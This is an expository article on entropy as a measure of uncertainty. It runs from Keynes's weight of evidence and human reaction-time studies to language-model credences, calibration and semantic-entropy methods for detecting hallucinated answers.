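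Token entropy does limit answer entropy. The final answer is part of the string, so its entropy can't exceed the entropy of the whole string, which is the sum of the expected token entropies. If that sum is close to zero, the model is nearly certain of both its words and its answer. But a low mean per token doesn't guarantee this when the text is long. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens with a mean of 0.05 bits per token has a total entropy of 50 bits, the same as an even choice among 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) texts, so the answer could still be very uncertain.

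The sum also covers every path the model could take, whereas a single reply shows the entropies along only one. This makes no difference in the toy example with ten fixed tokens, but it can in a long argument, because after an unlikely step the model may continue with much higher or lower entropy than it would have on its usual path.

### Balance and weight of evidence

A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of ½, and so should one who thinks the coin may be biased but has no idea how strongly or in which direction. Both forecasts have an entropy of 1 bit, but the first forecaster knows much more about the coin.

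John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between the evidence for and against it, while what he called the weight of an argument depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way, he wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

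Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, illustrates weight with an older example from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A bag contains red and black beans in an unknown proportion, and half the beans in a sample are red. The sample might contain two beans or a thousand. If every proportion was equally likely at the start and the bag is very large, the probability that the next bean is red after r red and b black beans is (r + 1)/(r + b + 2).

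| | 2 beans, 1 of them red | 1,000 beans, 500 of them red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the next bean is red | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Probability after ten more beans, all red | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Entropy after ten more beans, all red | 0.59 bits | 1.00 bits |

The samples give the same forecast and the same entropy, but ten more beans change one forecast a lot and the other hardly at all. Brian Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, brought this kind of stability, called resilience, into the philosophy of probability. Wolfgang Schwarz defines resilience as "invariance under conditionalisation", which means that the probability stays the same when one takes further information into account. Resilience is relative to the kind of information. News about the weather shouldn't change anyone's forecast for a fair coin, but a full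 physical description of the toss would.

More evidence can raise entropy instead of lowering it. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain disease. Before any test, the entropy of "ill or not ill" is 0.08 bits. A test comes back positive for 99% of people who are ill and 1% of people who aren't. A positive result tells a patient something important but leaves them less certain than before, because their chance of being ill is now 50% and the entropy has risen to 1 bit.

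On average, however, evidence can't raise entropy as long as the forecaster's probabilities are consistent. About 2% of people test positive. The other 98% test negative, which reduces their chance of illness to about 1 in 10,000 and the entropy of the forecast to 0.0015 bits. Averaged over both results, weighted by how often each occurs, the entropy after the test is 0.02 bits, down from 0.08. So entropy is a fair way to estimate how informative evidence will be before anyone has seen it, but a poor way to judge how much evidence a particular forecast is based on.

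Peden argues against Keynes's assumption that relevant evidence always adds weight. He imagines drawing a ticket from an urn of 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue, so the probability of a blue ticket is 0.1. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. This information is relevant, but it replaces an exact proportion with a vague one. Peden defends a measure by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, which represents each probability as an interval and defines weight as one minus the interval's width. By this measure, the new information lowers the weight from 1 to 0.2. The entropy was 0.47 bits before, and afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, depending on the true proportion.

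A more common approach is to put a probability distribution over the possible probabilities. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce treats weight this way, looking at how someone's confidence is spread over the possible objective chances of an event. As evidence accumulates, that confidence usually gathers around one value. The forecast for the next toss is the average of this distribution, and averaging removes the information about its spread.

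With such a distribution, the entropy of the next toss is the sum of two parts. One is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned the coin's true chance of heads. The other is the mutual information between that chance and the next toss. The formula is the same as the one for disagreement among several models, except that the possible chances of heads replace the models.

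| Belief about the coin's chance of heads | Entropy of the next toss | Remaining if the chance were known | Due to not knowing the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is certainly 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| The coin has two heads or two tails, with equal probability | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

A second-order distribution captures the difference between the coins, but its spread is not quite the same as weight. Evidence that rules out the middle values and leaves the extremes widens the spread, even though it adds to what we know about the coin.

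A language model outputs only one distribution for the next token, so all three beliefs look the same on the first toss. They can lead to different forecasts for several tosses. For a fair coin, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4. If every bias is equally likely, it is 1/3, because a first head makes a second one more likely. The entropy of the two tosses together is 2 bits for the fair coin and 1.92 bits for the coin of unknown bias. One could therefore test whether a model's even split reflects ignorance by adding evidence to the prompt, such as a record of ten heads in a row, and seeing how far the probabilities move. The result could mislead, since a model might also raise the probability of "heads" because the word keeps appearing.

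### Predicting text and believing it

Entropy doesn't change when the probabilities of two answers are swapped. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Sydney 0.05 as the capital of Australia, the entropy is 0.29 bits, and it is still 0.29 bits if the two probabilities are swapped. The same model might produce both distributions. It may favour Canberra when asked directly, but after the words "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a good predictor of text should favour Sydney. The entropy could be equally low both times, but low entropy in the second case doesn't mean that the model is confident that Sydney is the capital.

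A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that most researchers who attribute credences to these models mean it literally. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that the usual ways of measuring credences may not work even if models have them. One difficulty is that a model's output probabilities are for tokens, while credences are for propositions, so some principle has to link the two.

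Keeling and Street consider the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose that a model's next-token probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| First token of the reply | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.55 |
| Absolutely | 0.15 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| No | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

They examine three principles for turning such a distribution into a credence, and reject each one.

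- The credence is the probability of "Yes", here 0.55. This ignores "Absolutely", which says the same thing.
- The credence is the total for all the words that mean yes, here 0.70. This treats irrelevant tokens as if they were doubts about the film. Their examples of such tokens are "triangle" and "Basingstoke".
- The credence is the total for yes divided by the total for yes and no, here 0.70/0.80, or 0.88. This discards "Probably", which is neither a yes nor a no but does express an attitude to the claim.

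A better principle would have to include "Probably", but it is unclear how. The word already expresses a degree of confidence, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.12, with no obvious way to combine the two. The entropy also depends on which answers are counted. It is 1.88 bits over the five rows of the table, and 0.54 bits over yes and no alone, with their probabilities normalised.

Rewording a question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", can also change a model's probabilities, although the proposition is the same. Keeling and Street see no principled way to prefer one wording. They are less worried about temperature. A user's choice of temperature shouldn't alter what a model believes, but they suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is not arbitrary. Drawing from the full distribution, instead of only its most probable tokens, avoids distortion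 from the sampling method. Even so, they find no positive account of why a model's credences would show up in its answers.

One argument for treating a model's probabilities as credences comes from how models learn. An experimenter can pay people for forecasts according to a strictly proper scoring rule, so that they expect to earn the most by reporting their actual credences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that this doesn't carry over to a model, which can't receive the payment and may not care about money. Pretraining avoids this problem because log loss is a strictly proper rule and changes the model directly. But log loss scores forecasts of the next token in a document, and in a forum thread or a novel the likely continuation often isn't true.

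There is a fairly good case that a base model has something like a credence about the next token. Keeling and Street say that claims about a model's confidence would be easy to translate into plain statements about token probabilities if they concerned only which token comes next. The dispute is about claims of confidence in anything else.

Some sceptics go further and say that a system that only predicts text can't have beliefs about the world. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model might track which statements are true because that helps it predict text. Whether any model does this is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

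To answer it, they would look at a model's internal states, since its outputs depend on more than its beliefs. A model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but it would write different things. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, all of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
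- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what to output.

A probe's accuracy alone does not establish that it detects truth, as an earlier test by Levinstein and Herrmann shows. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probe had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Negations are easy to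 add to a test, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, in almost any list of uncontroversial facts, the sentences that are true are also the ones that are "true and believed by most Westerners".

Some evidence also supports belief-like states. In a 2023 study that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, Marks and Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to truth, then altered those activations and checked how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed in the model's answer. Such an effect is evidence of use. But the direction for positive statements about cities differed from the direction for negative ones, which counts against uniformity. Keeling and Street add that even a reliable internal signal of truth might not be a belief. A probe could instead be detecting desires that happen to correlate with the truth. Also, a plain marker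 for true or false would not be a degree of confidence.

Next-token probabilities meet some of the same four standards better than others. They are often accurate when the question is direct and the fact is well known. They are not guaranteed to be coherent. The softmax makes the probabilities add up to one after each prompt, but a model could still give "Yes" 0.9 for "Is Paris in France?" and 0.4 for "Is it false that Paris is in France?" Each distribution would be valid, but the two would be inconsistent as credences. The probabilities may also lack uniformity, because the same fact can receive a high probability after a question and a low one after the opening of a joke. The standard of use requires a belief to help explain why the model produces a certain distribution, which the distribution itself can't do.

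For many practical purposes, none of this has to be settled. Keeling and Street point out that an engineer who wants to know how much to trust an answer only needs a number that matches how often such answers are right, whether or not that number reflects a credence. They add that calibration would not satisfy researchers who want honest models, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

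Dixon takes the engineer's side and does not claim to reach a model's "true belief". Dixon treats the word probabilities as measurements, like instrument readings, and uses separate data to determine how to convert them into probabilities for the states of interest. In the patient example, phrases for an urgent case have a total probability of 0.60. After calibration, the probabilities might be 0.51 that the case is urgent, 0.48 for a second possible state and 0.01 for a third. The entropy is 1.49 bits over the meanings of the phrases and 1.07 bits over the patient's possible states.

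## Experiments on human uncertainty

Within a few years of Shannon's 1948 paper, psychologists began testing whether entropy corresponds to anything a person would recognise as uncertainty. They treated a person as a communication channel, with a signal coming in through the senses and a response going out. If the channel carries information at a fixed rate, people should take longer to respond to a signal with more entropy.

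### Reaction time and bits

Hick (1952) arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle, one of which lit up every five seconds. The participant rested each finger on a Morse key assigned to one lamp and had to press the key for the lamp that lit. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Hick was the only participant in his first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, then varied the number of lamps from two to ten and discarded his errors. His reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps, n. The formula log(n + 1) fitted better than log n, and Hick took the added 1 to represent the possibility that no lamp would light.

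Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people react more slowly when there are more alternatives. Hick attributed this to the amount of information in the signal. To test the explanation, he and a second participant made errors on purpose, and he calculated how much information their responses still carried about the lamps. The same relation between information and reaction time held, and he concluded that people extract information at a constant rate on average. In his task, each doubling of the number of lamps added one bit of information and about 200 milliseconds to the reaction time.

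If entropy itself slows people down, it shouldn't matter where the entropy comes from. Hyman (1953) had participants call out a name for each light and varied the entropy in three ways. The examples in this table are simpler than his conditions.

| What changes | Example | Entropy per light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of lights | Four equally likely lights become eight | 2 bits to 3 bits |
| Their probabilities | Four equal lights become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 | 2 bits to 1.75 bits |
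| Their order | Two lights in random order become two lights that each repeat 80% of the time | 1 bit to 0.72 bits |

In all three cases, reaction time T increased linearly with entropy H, following T = a + bH, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This relationship, the Hick–Hyman law, looked like strong evidence that Shannon's formula describes something in the mind. A count of the alternatives could have explained only the first of the table's three rows.

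The linear relation between entropy and reaction time holds from about 1 bit to 3 or 4 bits. With more alternatives, people usually respond faster than it predicts, and their reaction time seldom exceeds a second however many signals are possible. They also respond faster than predicted to very improbable signals. When they hurry, they lose information faster than they save time once their errors leave more than about 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the signal.

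### Tasks with almost no slope

Leonard (1959) rested each of his participants' fingers on a small vibrator and asked them to press whichever one vibrated. Adding more vibrators made almost no difference to reaction time. Mowbray found the same when people read numerals aloud. Liu and colleagues attributed this to compatibility, meaning how naturally a response goes with a signal. It is easier to say "five" on seeing a 5 than to say a letter that an experimenter has assigned to it, and reaction time rises less with the number of alternatives when the pairing is more natural.

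Practice has a similar effect. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues review, two months of training cut the slope from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. In another, after more than 75,000 trials, people responded almost as fast when there were 1,023 possible signals (10 bits) as when there were 31 (5 bits).

These results don't affect the mathematics of entropy, but they rule out treating reaction time as a general measure of uncertainty. Eight equally likely vibrations have an entropy of 3 bits, the same as eight equally likely lamps, and the participant is no better able to predict which will come. Yet someone who inferred uncertainty from reaction time would conclude that Leonard's participants had hardly any. The slope in Hick's task must largely reflect the work of matching a lamp to the right finger. In the original experiments every signal had its own response, so uncertainty about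 which signal would appear and about which response to make always rose together.

Kornblum (1969) argued that repeated signals caused much of the effect that others had attributed to information in the lamp experiments. People respond faster when a signal repeats, and with n equally likely signals in random order, each signal has a 1/n chance of repeating the previous one. Going from two lamps to eight therefore raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3, but it also cuts the share of repetitions from 50% to 12.5%.

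When the order of signals isn't random, the repetition rate can change without changing the entropy. With two lights, the entropy is 0.72 bits whether each light repeats 80% of the time or 20%, because alternations in the second case are as predictable as repetitions in the first. The Hick–Hyman law therefore predicts the same average reaction time for both sequences, but people react faster when there are more repetitions.

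Repetition can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. Suppose a repeated signal always takes 300 milliseconds and a new one 400. The averages for two, four and eight lamps are then 350, 375 and 388 milliseconds. Each doubling adds about half as much time as the one before, whereas Hick and Hyman found roughly equal increases. To produce equal increases, the times for repeated or new signals must also depend on the number of lamps.

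### Shannon's warning and Luce's objection

In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial of 1956, Shannon wrote that information theory had perhaps "ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He accepted that the theory might prove useful in psychology, but insisted that only experiments, not the mathematics, could show whether a person behaves like an ideal decoder.

Donald Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, explains why Hick's law doesn't follow from the mathematics. The derivation assumes that people work at or near their maximum capacity, in Shannon's sense. But a channel reaches that capacity only by encoding very long messages as a whole, which requires it to store earlier signals while later ones arrive. Hick's participants answered each lamp as it lit. People are also bad at delaying their responses. In figures that Laming reproduces, students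 were right 98.8% of the time when they had to respond one signal late, 92.9% when two signals late and 69.8% when three signals late. Laming had himself used information theory to explain reaction times in a 1968 book, but later wrote that the idea "does not work."

In 2003, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce wrote that he thought his field had largely given up information theory mainly because the theory treats the possible signals as a set without any structure, so that swapping two of them changes nothing. That suits an engineer, who doesn't care what a message is about. But the things psychologists show people vary in how similar they are to one another, and the similarity affects what people do.

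A table of loudness judgments in Laming's paper shows what gets lost. Participants heard ten tones, from 68 to 86 decibels in steps of 2, and had to say which one they had heard. These are their answers to the 76-decibel tone:

| Answer (dB) | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times given | 1 | 9 | 43 | 108 | 45 | 9 |

The listeners were right half the time and within one step 91% of the time. The entropy of their answers is 1.85 bits. It would still be 1.85 bits if the 107 wrong answers had fallen on the quietest and loudest tones in the set, in groups of the same sizes, although we would then say that the listeners had hardly any idea how loud the tone was.

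Luce made an exception for cases with only two possible signals, where there is little structure to ignore. Theories of how people detect a faint signal in noise use probabilities in much the same way, and they have succeeded. By his argument, entropy should measure uncertainty best on yes-or-no questions and worst where some wrong answers are much closer to the truth than others.

### Choosing which question to ask

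Nelson's *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* also attributes the decline to the difficulty of connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are. That connection matters when people decide what to find out next. A doctor who can order only one test, for example, has to compare tests before seeing the results. The doctor could choose the test that is expected to reduce entropy the most (information gain) or the one that most improves the chance of a correct diagnosis (probability gain).

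The two rules often agree, but one can construct cases where they don't. Suppose 70 of 100 plankton specimens belong to species A and 30 to species B, and someone may look at either the claw or the eye before naming a specimen's species.

| Feature seen | Species A | Species B | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black claw | 40 | 0 | A |
| White claw | 30 | 30 | either |
| Yellow eye | 14 | 24 | B |
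| Black eye | 56 | 6 | A |

Guessing A every time without looking classifies 70 specimens correctly. Looking at the claw leaves the total at 70, because A is never a worse guess than B, while looking at the eye raises it to 80. But the claw identifies 40 specimens with certainty, so it lowers entropy more, by 0.28 bits on average compared with 0.24 for the eye. The claw therefore has the higher information gain, and the eye has the higher probability gain.

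*Experience Matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) tested people on cases, found by computer search, in which the rival rules disagree most sharply. Participants first learned the probabilities from experience, by classifying simulated plankton and getting feedback after each specimen. The experimenters then hid the features and let each participant uncover one before answering. Probability gain predicted their choices better than information gain did, and better than the other rules tested, including one that favours whichever feature is most likely to give certainty. Participants who were given the probabilities as written statistics instead behaved differently, so the result depends on how people learn the probabilities.

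Probability gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured as one minus the probability of the most likely answer. People judged on a single guess have good reason to use it, so the experiment doesn't show that people always measure uncertainty this way. It does show that Shannon entropy isn't the default in a task where only the best answer counts.

A rule based only on the top probability fails on other tasks. In a game of Twenty Questions with 16 equally likely suspects, any yes-or-no question raises the chance of naming the right one from 1/16 to 2/16, whether it splits the suspects eight and eight or one and fifteen. An experienced player asks the question that splits them evenly, which also has the higher information gain, at 1 bit compared with 0.34 bits for the one-and-fifteen split.

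Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, place all these measures in a single family, which the mathematicians Sharma and Mittal had introduced in the 1970s:

H(r, t) = [1 − (Σ pʳ)^((t−1)/(r−1))] / (t − 1)

The order r controls how much likely outcomes count compared with unlikely ones. As r and the degree t both approach 1, the formula becomes Shannon entropy in nats. When both are 2, it is Brier entropy, 1 − Σp². When t is 2 and r grows without limit, it approaches one minus the highest probability. For a fixed r, changing t never changes which of two distributions is more uncertain. But it rescales the measure, and because the value of a question is an average over its possible answers, rescaling can change which question is best.

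Some measures with two adjustable parameters can handle both the plankton and the suspects cases. The values that four of them give for each choice are shown below.

| Measure | Claw | Eye | Even split | One against fifteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Brier entropy | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One minus the top probability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
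| r = 2, t = 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Only the last measure ranks both the eye and the even split above their alternatives. Crupi and colleagues compared measures from the family with published data on human choices in this way. Such a comparison can rule some measures out. But because the family has two free parameters, many neighbouring measures will fit equally well, so it would be rash to call any single one the human measure of uncertainty.

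### Models and survey respondents

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared people's and language models' uncertainty on 2,998 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys of 2017 to 2023. The questions had 3.77 options on average, and answers such as "don't know" were removed. They measured human uncertainty about each question as the entropy of the percentages of people who chose each option. They then gave ten small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the same options labelled with letters, asked each model which one it most agreed with, and recorded the next-token distribution.

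They calculated several measures from that distribution. Total entropy covers the whole vocabulary, and choice entropy covers only the available letters. Other entropies cover the k most probable tokens, or the most probable tokens up to a total probability of p. Nine of these entropies had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human uncertainty in every model: total entropy, choice entropy, the five with k from 5 to 100, and the two with p set to 0.9 and 0.95. The probability of the most likely token had a weaker correlation, which in some models was below 0.3, the threshold Moore and colleagues set for a meaningful correlation.

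The models' opinions were a much poorer match.

| Comparison with people | Range over the ten models | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same favourite answer | 27% to 43% | about 26.5% |
| Distance between rankings of the options (0 = identical, 1 = reversed) | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.5 |

Larger models and those trained to follow instructions matched people's favourite answer more often, but no model ranked the options much better than a random order would. Moore and colleagues suggest that the method of asking may partly explain this, because earlier work that presented each option in a separate prompt found closer agreement on preferences. They also point out that the training data contain only the token that came next, not which others would have been acceptable second choices.

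A model can match the spread of people's answers and still miss their preferences, because entropy doesn't depend on which option has which probability. If people split 70, 15, 10 and 5% over four options and a model assigns the same percentages in reverse order, both distributions have an entropy of 1.32 bits, but the model gives the highest probability to the answer people choose least.

Pooling questions with different numbers of options could produce a correlation even if a model had no information about which topics divide people. The maximum entropy rises from 1 bit for two options to 3 bits for eight, both for human answers and for the model's choice entropy. The comparison also favours entropies over measures like the top probability, because the human figure is itself an entropy. Finally, a country can split evenly on a question even if everyone is certain of their answer. Moore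 and colleagues use group disagreement only because individual uncertainty is hard to measure.

They also tested the nine measures on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark where every question has four options and one correct answer. With the number of options fixed, choice entropy had a mild to moderate correlation with correctness for nearly every model and subject, while the other measures generally had weaker correlations. In one model, an early version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, higher entropy was weakly associated with more correct answers on every measure except choice entropy. Yet all nine measures had tracked disagreement among people in that model too.

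## Question-answering tests: token entropy against entropy over meanings

On the exam questions that Moore and colleagues used, entropy over the four answer letters correlated with correctness more reliably than entropy over the whole vocabulary. Most questions people ask a language model have no lettered options, so the model has to word the answer itself. It then divides probability among the possible wordings, even if they all mean the same thing. Researchers first treated this as a problem for choosing answers, and only later as a problem for entropy.

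### Wordings that compete for probability

Researchers usually tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, on multiple-choice questions by calculating the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and taking the most probable one as the model's answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued in *Surface Form Competition* that this method underrates the models. One of their questions asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a correct answer that isn't among the options. That leaves little for the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can end up as the most probable option. GPT-3 also gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but the order reversed when "USA" was written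 as "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides out how common a phrase is to begin with:

score = P(answer given the question) / P(answer given a generic lead-in)

Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.010 after the question and 0.005 after the words "the answer is:" alone, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.00001. After the question, "Puddle" is five times as probable as "Whirlpool bath". But the question only doubled the probability of "Puddle", while it multiplied that of "Whirlpool bath" by 200, so "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

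The correction had or tied for the best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the 16 test sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, from 33% to 58%. It did badly on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the natural continuation of a passage, scoring 54% compared with 77% for the average log-probability per token.

It is less clear that competition between wordings explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect, so that the model scored one fixed sentence ("the bar closed") after each option ("It was 3 AM so"). With only one string to score, there is no competition. In one example, changing "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30 AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original question, but made almost no difference in the reversed one. But over the whole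 test, plain probability did better on the reversed questions in only four of the eight models. The largest model scored 84% on the reversed questions and 85% on the originals, while the correction scored 89% on the originals. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed questions are phrased less naturally. That may be true, but it leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to put an upper limit on the harm from competition between wordings. Unlisted wordings can only have the probability left over from the listed options. If two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be 0.45, still less than the first option's 0.55.

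They then tried to remove the competition between wordings by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. With just two examples, wording could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. But accuracy didn't always improve. In FLAN-T5, which was trained on instructions, accuracy rose with the probability on the listed options (a rank correlation of 1.00 on all three tests). In OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, accuracy tended to fall as that probability rose, with a correlation of −0.84 on the MMLU exam questions and −0.91 on a test of common sense.

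On MMLU, listing the options in the prompt without the question raised the average probability on the options from zero to 67%, but accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the probability on the options by only 3. A prompt that shows which strings are allowed can therefore make the next-token distribution much more focused, which lowers the entropy over the whole vocabulary whether or not the model can identify the correct option.

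### An algorithm for merging answers

Open-ended questions have no fixed set of options to assign probability to. Semantic entropy, as Kuhn and colleagues defined it, instead groups the model's answers by meaning after the model generates them.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Start a group with the first answer. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group, using a second model that judges entailment. If each answer implies the other in the context of the question, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts its own.
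3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

Comparing an answer with only one member of a group saves work, but it assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. This is true of meaning, but an imperfect classifier's judgments can be inconsistent, and the groups may then depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that its judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

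Here is an invented sample of ten answers to the question of who wrote *Middlemarch*:

| Answer | Times sampled | Probability of the string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| George Eliot | 5 | 0.50 |
| It was George Eliot | 2 | 0.12 |
| George Eliot wrote it | 1 | 0.08 |
| Jane Austen | 1 | 0.15 |
| Charlotte Brontë | 1 | 0.05 |

The first three strings share a meaning and have a combined probability of 0.70, while the other two each have their own meaning. The remaining 0.10 belongs to strings that never appeared. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one gives an entropy of 1.27 nats over the strings and 0.65 nats over the three meanings.

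Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, with about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA asks trivia questions without any source text, and CoQA asks about a passage that the model can read. With the largest model and ten samples per question, they found:

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers counted as correct | 50.6% | 82.3% |
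| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |

Semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than entropy over strings, and its lead over length-corrected string entropy widened with more samples. It worked best at a temperature of 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples were too alike to reveal any disagreement, and at higher ones the answers got worse.

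Kuhn and colleagues used a crude rule to label answers right or wrong. They counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, was above 0.3. In the usual version of that score, "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29 against the reference "Paris", so this correct answer would be marked wrong because of its length. They got similar results with other rules, including exact matching, and most reference answers in TriviaQA are very short, which reduces the problem.

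### The 2023 formula and its correction

A more serious problem is the formula that Kuhn and colleagues gave for step 4:

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/k) Σ log p(group)

where k is the number of groups in the sample. They describe it as an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but it isn't one, because it gives every group the same weight however improbable the group is. For the *Middlemarch* answers it gives 1.75 nats, although three outcomes can't have an entropy above log 3, or 1.10 nats. With two meanings, it even moves in the wrong direction:

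| Probabilities of the two meanings | Entropy (nats) | 2023 formula (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

The number of groups, k, probably helps explain how a score with this fault could reach an AUROC of 0.83. As long as the group probabilities sum to at most one, the formula never gives less than log k, so the score tends to rise with the number of distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, that number alone had an AUROC of 0.79. The 2023 results are good evidence that disagreement between sampled answers predicts errors, but weaker evidence about Shannon entropy itself.

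Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, replaced the formula in a study published in *Nature*. They rescale the group probabilities to add up to one, then weight each group by its own probability:

semantic entropy ≈ −Σ P(group) log P(group)

This gives 0.65 nats for *Middlemarch*. The rescaling matters because the length correction applied to each string's probability can make the groups' probabilities add up to more than one.

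Step 3 is also biased. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho point out that adding up the probabilities of sampled strings gives a biased estimate of a meaning's probability. The sum leaves out every wording that wasn't sampled, so it misses more of the probability of a meaning with many wordings. Suppose two meanings each have a probability of 0.5, but one has a single wording and the other has a hundred wordings of 0.005 each. Ten samples might contain the first meaning's only wording five times and five different wordings of the second. The distinct strings add up to 0.5 for the first meaning and 0.025 for the second, which rescale to 0.95 and 0.05. The estimated entropy is 0.19 nats, while the true entropy is 0.69 nats.

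Park and Cho use the share of samples in each group instead, which would be 0.5 and 0.5 here. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a "discrete" version of their method for models whose probabilities are hidden. It gives 0.64 nats for *Middlemarch*, and they found it detects errors about as well as their main version.

### Results from the *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes correctly answer KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answer KRAS G12D.

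They tested six open chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Each dataset supplied 400 test questions, and the models answered in one sentence without seeing any source text. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
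| The model's probability that its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no labelled answers.

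Semantic entropy's gain comes from cases where a model words the same answer in different ways. In one example, a model was asked which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, and it gave several differently worded sentences that all named the industrial sector. String entropy marked the answer as a likely confabulation, but semantic entropy didn't. For a question about the function of the protein STARD10, the samples described cell movement, meiosis and fat metabolism, and both scores were high.

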